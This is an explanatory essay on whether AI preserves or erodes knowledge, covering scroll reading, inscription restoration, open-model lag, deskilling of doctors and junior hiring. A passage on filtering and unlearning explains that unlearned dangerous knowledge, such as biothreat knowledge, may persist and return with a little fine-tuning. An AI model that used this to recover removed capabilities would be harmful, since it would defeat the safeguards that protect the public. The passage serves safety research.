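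Giving participants more time would be cheaper than recruiting thousands of them. Suppose AI makes success one and a half times as likely. If it raises the success rate from 5 to 7.5 per cent, the organisers need nearly 2,000 people in each group to detect the difference. If a longer trial let 30 per cent succeed without AI and 45 per cent with it, they would need about 210 in each group.

Even that would be a large undertaking, since Hong's participants could have spent up to 24,000 hours in the laboratory between them. But Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. A trial there would need independent assessors, because the companies would be helping to pay for a test of their own products.

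If the AI group did about as well as the group with a teacher, and both did much better than the group with ordinary sources, AI would be supplying much of the missing skill. If only the group with a teacher did well, the teacher would be providing something current models cannot. If all three groups did badly, the organisers would need to check whether people had run out of time, since even good teaching cannot replace months of practice.

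## Whether AI makes knowledge harder to lose or to withhold

An AI system that can teach beginners might preserve a skill after the last human teacher has died. Scholars also use AI to read texts that nobody could read before. Anyone who copies a published model copies whatever it has learned. But a developer can keep a model private or leave certain knowledge out of it, and people who rely on AI may lose skills they no longer practise.

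### Burnt scrolls and broken inscriptions

The eruption of Vesuvius in 79 CE turned the library of a villa at Herculaneum to charcoal. Many of its papyrus scrolls survived, but people destroyed the ones they tried to unroll. Brent Seales, who pioneered a way to read the scrolls without opening them, says in Scientific American that about 400 remain intact.

In June 2026 the Vesuvius Challenge, a donation-funded project that Seales co-founded, announced that it had read one scroll from end to end. According to the project's *We read an entire scroll* (2026), the team scanned the roll with high-resolution X-rays at a research centre in Grenoble, traced the coiled sheet through the scan and flattened it on a computer. Machine-learning models then picked out the ink, which is almost indistinguishable from the charred papyrus, and specialists in ancient papyri transcribed the Greek.

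The team read everything that survives of the scroll, but that is much less than its author wrote. People who tried to open it by hand in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries destroyed the outer layers and left a core about 8 centimetres high, from a scroll that was originally 19 to 24 centimetres high. The surviving text therefore consists of the lower parts of about 22 columns, with gaps. It comes from a work on ethics written in the second century BCE, probably by a Stoic. Reading it is still a real recovery, because scholars had given up on the scroll. In ESRF's *The day the Herculaneum scrolls began speaking again*, the papyrologist Federica Nicolardi says that the scroll "was deemed completely unreadable" in the 1980s.

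A model trained to find faint ink might also find letters that are not there. The team had a good check on this for a second scroll, part of which contestants had read in 2023. A sharper scan made the ink directly visible, and it matched the earlier reading. Vesuvius Challenge's *A New $1M Grand Prize for 2027* reports that the project has now unwrapped about 140 columns of that scroll, but that its methods still need human help. The project is offering the prize because only full automation would get through the collection in a reasonable time.

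The ink in the scrolls survives, but parts of many Roman inscriptions have broken off and are lost. Historians fill these gaps by looking for inscriptions with similar wording. Aeneas, an AI model that Google DeepMind (2025) trained on more than 176,000 Latin inscriptions, finds these parallels and predicts the missing text, even when nobody knows how many letters are missing. It can also date an inscription to within 13 years, according to Nature Asia.

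Twenty-three historians tried Aeneas on realistic research tasks. Scimex's *AI could help us decipher fragmented ancient texts* reports that they found its suggestions useful in 90 per cent of cases and that their confidence in key tasks rose by 44 per cent. Historians working with Aeneas also restored texts and identified their places of origin better than historians or the model alone. Whalen quotes Colavito, who cautions that DeepMind presents the results as starting points, not definitive answers. That caution is fair for any single restoration. A prediction based on similar inscriptions is likely to be good for a standard phrase, such as an emperor's titles, but it cannot reliably recover a detail that appeared on only one stone.

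Neither method can recover a process that the original writers did not fully describe. Even complete Fogbank files could not have explained an impurity that the makers did not know was important. A newly read text could still show that a forgotten technique existed, or suggest what to try, but somebody would have to do the experiments.

### How long a developer can keep a capability private

Users of a closed AI model send their requests to the developer's computers, so the developer can refuse a request, close an account or switch the model off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, run them in private and pass them on. The developer can stop distributing the model but cannot recall the copies. An open-weight model is therefore a good example of what Bostrom meant by a ball that nobody can put back in the urn, provided people still have computers that can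 run it.

A developer that keeps its own model closed cannot stop other companies from publishing one that is just as good. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated how long this takes, using a single score that combines many tests of AI models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three months in an earlier estimate covering January 2023 to October 2025.

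The length of the lag depends on what counts as "significantly better". Epoch AI repeatedly resampled its test results to estimate the uncertainty in its scores, and it counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When it required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 with a score of 151.6. That was above the 150.0 scored by GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August, but below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored in November.

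Four months is very short even compared with the roughly five years that the hydrogen bomb design and public-key cryptography each remained unknown to rivals. A company that publishes a model also makes it available to anyone with enough computing power, whereas the Soviet success with the hydrogen bomb did not make the bomb available to everyone.

The true lag of open models may be longer. Epoch AI says that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve their scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the gap is almost twice what public tests show. If that applied to Epoch AI's figure, the lag would be closer to eight months. But the analysis also notes that some outside companies run open models badly, which makes the models look worse than they are.

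Leading companies also do not release all their best models. A company that used a model privately for six months before releasing it would have the capability to itself for about ten months before an open model caught up. And an average lag across many tests may be a poor guide to the lag for any one ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. Someone worried about AI helping people make biological weapons would need to know the lag for that ability, which might be longer or shorter.

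The lag also depends on companies continuing to publish their models. If every company able to train a leading model kept its model closed, the lag would grow. But any one of them could end the restriction by publishing its model, and the others could not reverse that.

### Removing knowledge from a model

Developers can also publish a model that lacks some dangerous knowledge, for example by filtering its training data. Before training, a quick keyword search flags documents that may cover the unwanted topic, and a small AI model then selects which of them to remove.

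Filtering is no use for a model that already exists, because the developer would have to train it again from the beginning. Unlearning is a cheaper alternative that changes the finished model. In a simple version, the developer adjusts the parameters to make this quantity as small as possible:

error on text to keep − λ × error on text to remove

The minus sign rewards the model for getting worse at the unwanted topic, while the first term discourages it from getting worse at everything else. The number λ (lambda) sets the balance between the two. A model can score well on this formula by losing the knowledge or by just no longer producing it. If it has only stopped producing the knowledge, much of it may still be in the parameters, and a little further training can often bring it back.

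In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering holds up better. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on such text. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Safeguards added after the main training had withstood less than a tenth as much further training. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated tests.

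The filtered models could still use the missing information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore works best for knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. It does much less to withhold widely published information, although a beginner might not know where to look.

O'Brien and colleagues worked with models much smaller than the leading ones. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from related science that the filter left in. They also measured the models' knowledge only with test questions, not laboratory work. Even if filtering works as well on large models, it affects only the models whose developers use it, and anyone who has an older, unfiltered open-weight model can keep it.

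Filtering and unlearning therefore resemble the loss of a skill in one workshop while others still practise it. They make the knowledge harder to recover for somebody who has only that model, but the original documents still contain it and specialists still know it.

### Doctors who work with AI

AI can also cause people to lose abilities by making those abilities less necessary. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen. The centres switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

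The researchers compared examinations without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

| Examinations | Patients | Doctor found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. Even with AI, their detection rate was no higher than it had been before they had AI.

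But nobody randomly assigned doctors to start using AI, and at about the same time, on 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its screening programme. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more hurried, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything. The fall was largest at the centres that had started with the highest rates, as would be expected if those rates had been partly luck.

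The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may mainly have missed less serious growths. Three months is also little time for someone with decades of practice to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors accustomed to AI help become less motivated and focused without it. If so, the doctors could still recognise an adenoma but had lost a habit of attention, which they might regain quickly.

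Other researchers have found no such decline. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls a study by Okumura and colleagues "a reassuring signal" about colonoscopy with AI. AI might train doctors in settings where they look for themselves before the software marks the screen, and make them careless in settings where they don't.

### Whether fewer beginners are being trained

Experienced doctors learned to examine patients before they had AI. A more lasting loss could occur if employers gave AI the simple tasks that beginners once learned from. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for signs of this in the payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026.

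They found no general loss of jobs to AI. But from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI, while it grew by about 10 per cent in the others. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the others, up from a shortfall of 15 per cent a year earlier. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

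*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary by the same economists, adds that young people's employment fell in occupations that rely on explicit knowledge, while experienced workers' employment rose in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. This is what one would expect if AI can replace explicit knowledge more easily than tacit knowledge. That would be a problem for employers, because today's experienced workers acquired their tacit knowledge in junior jobs.

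The economists checked how much the gap shrank after accounting for other differences between occupations, but they do not claim to have shown that AI caused it. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using a slightly different sample and method from those behind the 19 per cent figure.

| Difference between occupations taken into account | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
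|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Exposure to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Working from home | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

The last figure is too uncertain to rule out a gap of zero. Adjusting for education halves the gap, which could mean that something other than AI has reduced demand for young graduates. It could also mean that AI does the kind of work graduates are hired for, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect the economists wanted to measure.

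Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think remote work explains the fall in junior hiring better than AI does. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. AI and remote work each seemed to account for a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new jobs going to junior workers when Lambert and Schindler examined them separately, but when they examined the two together, the effect of remote work remained while the effect of AI shrank sharply and often disappeared. They argue that managers find it harder to supervise and teach beginners at a distance.

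Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (August 2026) reported a similar result from the economist Joshua Mask. He found that new workers in occupations suited to remote work earned less than other new workers, and found no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors used Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, most of the employment gap remained. Brynjolfsson's team counted young people in work, while Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share of new hires. Lambert and Schindler's data also stop in 2025, and the employment gap kept widening in 2026. AI may therefore have become more important since then, but the evidence does not yet show how much of the decline it caused.

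The fall in junior hiring matters for the survival of skills whatever its cause, but it is not large enough to threaten most occupations. In Henrich's model, a skill that lost 19 per cent of its learners would decline only if it already had close to the minimum number it needed. Some employers may also be hiring people when they are a few years older, since the gap for workers aged 26 to 30 was only about 5 points and could be due to chance. Worse teaching could do more damage than fewer learners, and payroll records do not show what junior workers learn.

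### Knowledge that only machines hold

If people stopped practising a skill because AI systems did it better, the knowledge would in one way be safer than before. A skilled worker takes years to train a successor, but anyone can copy an open-weight model in hours and store it in many places, so no single death or fire would destroy the knowledge. It would be less safe in a closed model, because the company that owns the model could go bankrupt or replace it with a newer one that was worse at the skill.

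But copies of one model have the same faults, so they could fail together, as the Royal Navy's juice ration did. Somebody who still practised the skill might notice, but people who had never done the task would find it harder to tell a good result from a bad one. They would also need computers, electricity and compatible software to use the model.

How much this matters depends on how long people would need to take over again. Suppose the machines became unusable for some task once a century. If enough people still practised the task, they might take over in a month. If everyone had to learn it from the beginning, they might need ten years, roughly the time it takes to train a weapons designer. The machines would be equally reliable in both cases, but people would be without the capability 120 times as long in the second.

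Hospitals could partly measure whether AI erodes doctors' skill by randomly choosing some centres to switch it off for several months. If detection rates recovered within weeks, the doctors had only become less attentive, but if the rates stayed low, the doctors had probably lost some skill. It would be more important to compare doctors who trained before AI with those who have never worked without it, because the second group may have no earlier skill to recover.

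Organisations could also test how well a stored AI model preserves know-how. Every few years, a new team could try to do a critical job using only the model and its files, without help from anyone who had done it before. A second team could try it with the old documents and no AI. If the first team succeeded much sooner, the model would have preserved something the documents left out. If both teams got stuck at the same step, the organisation would know which skill its staff needed to keep practising.
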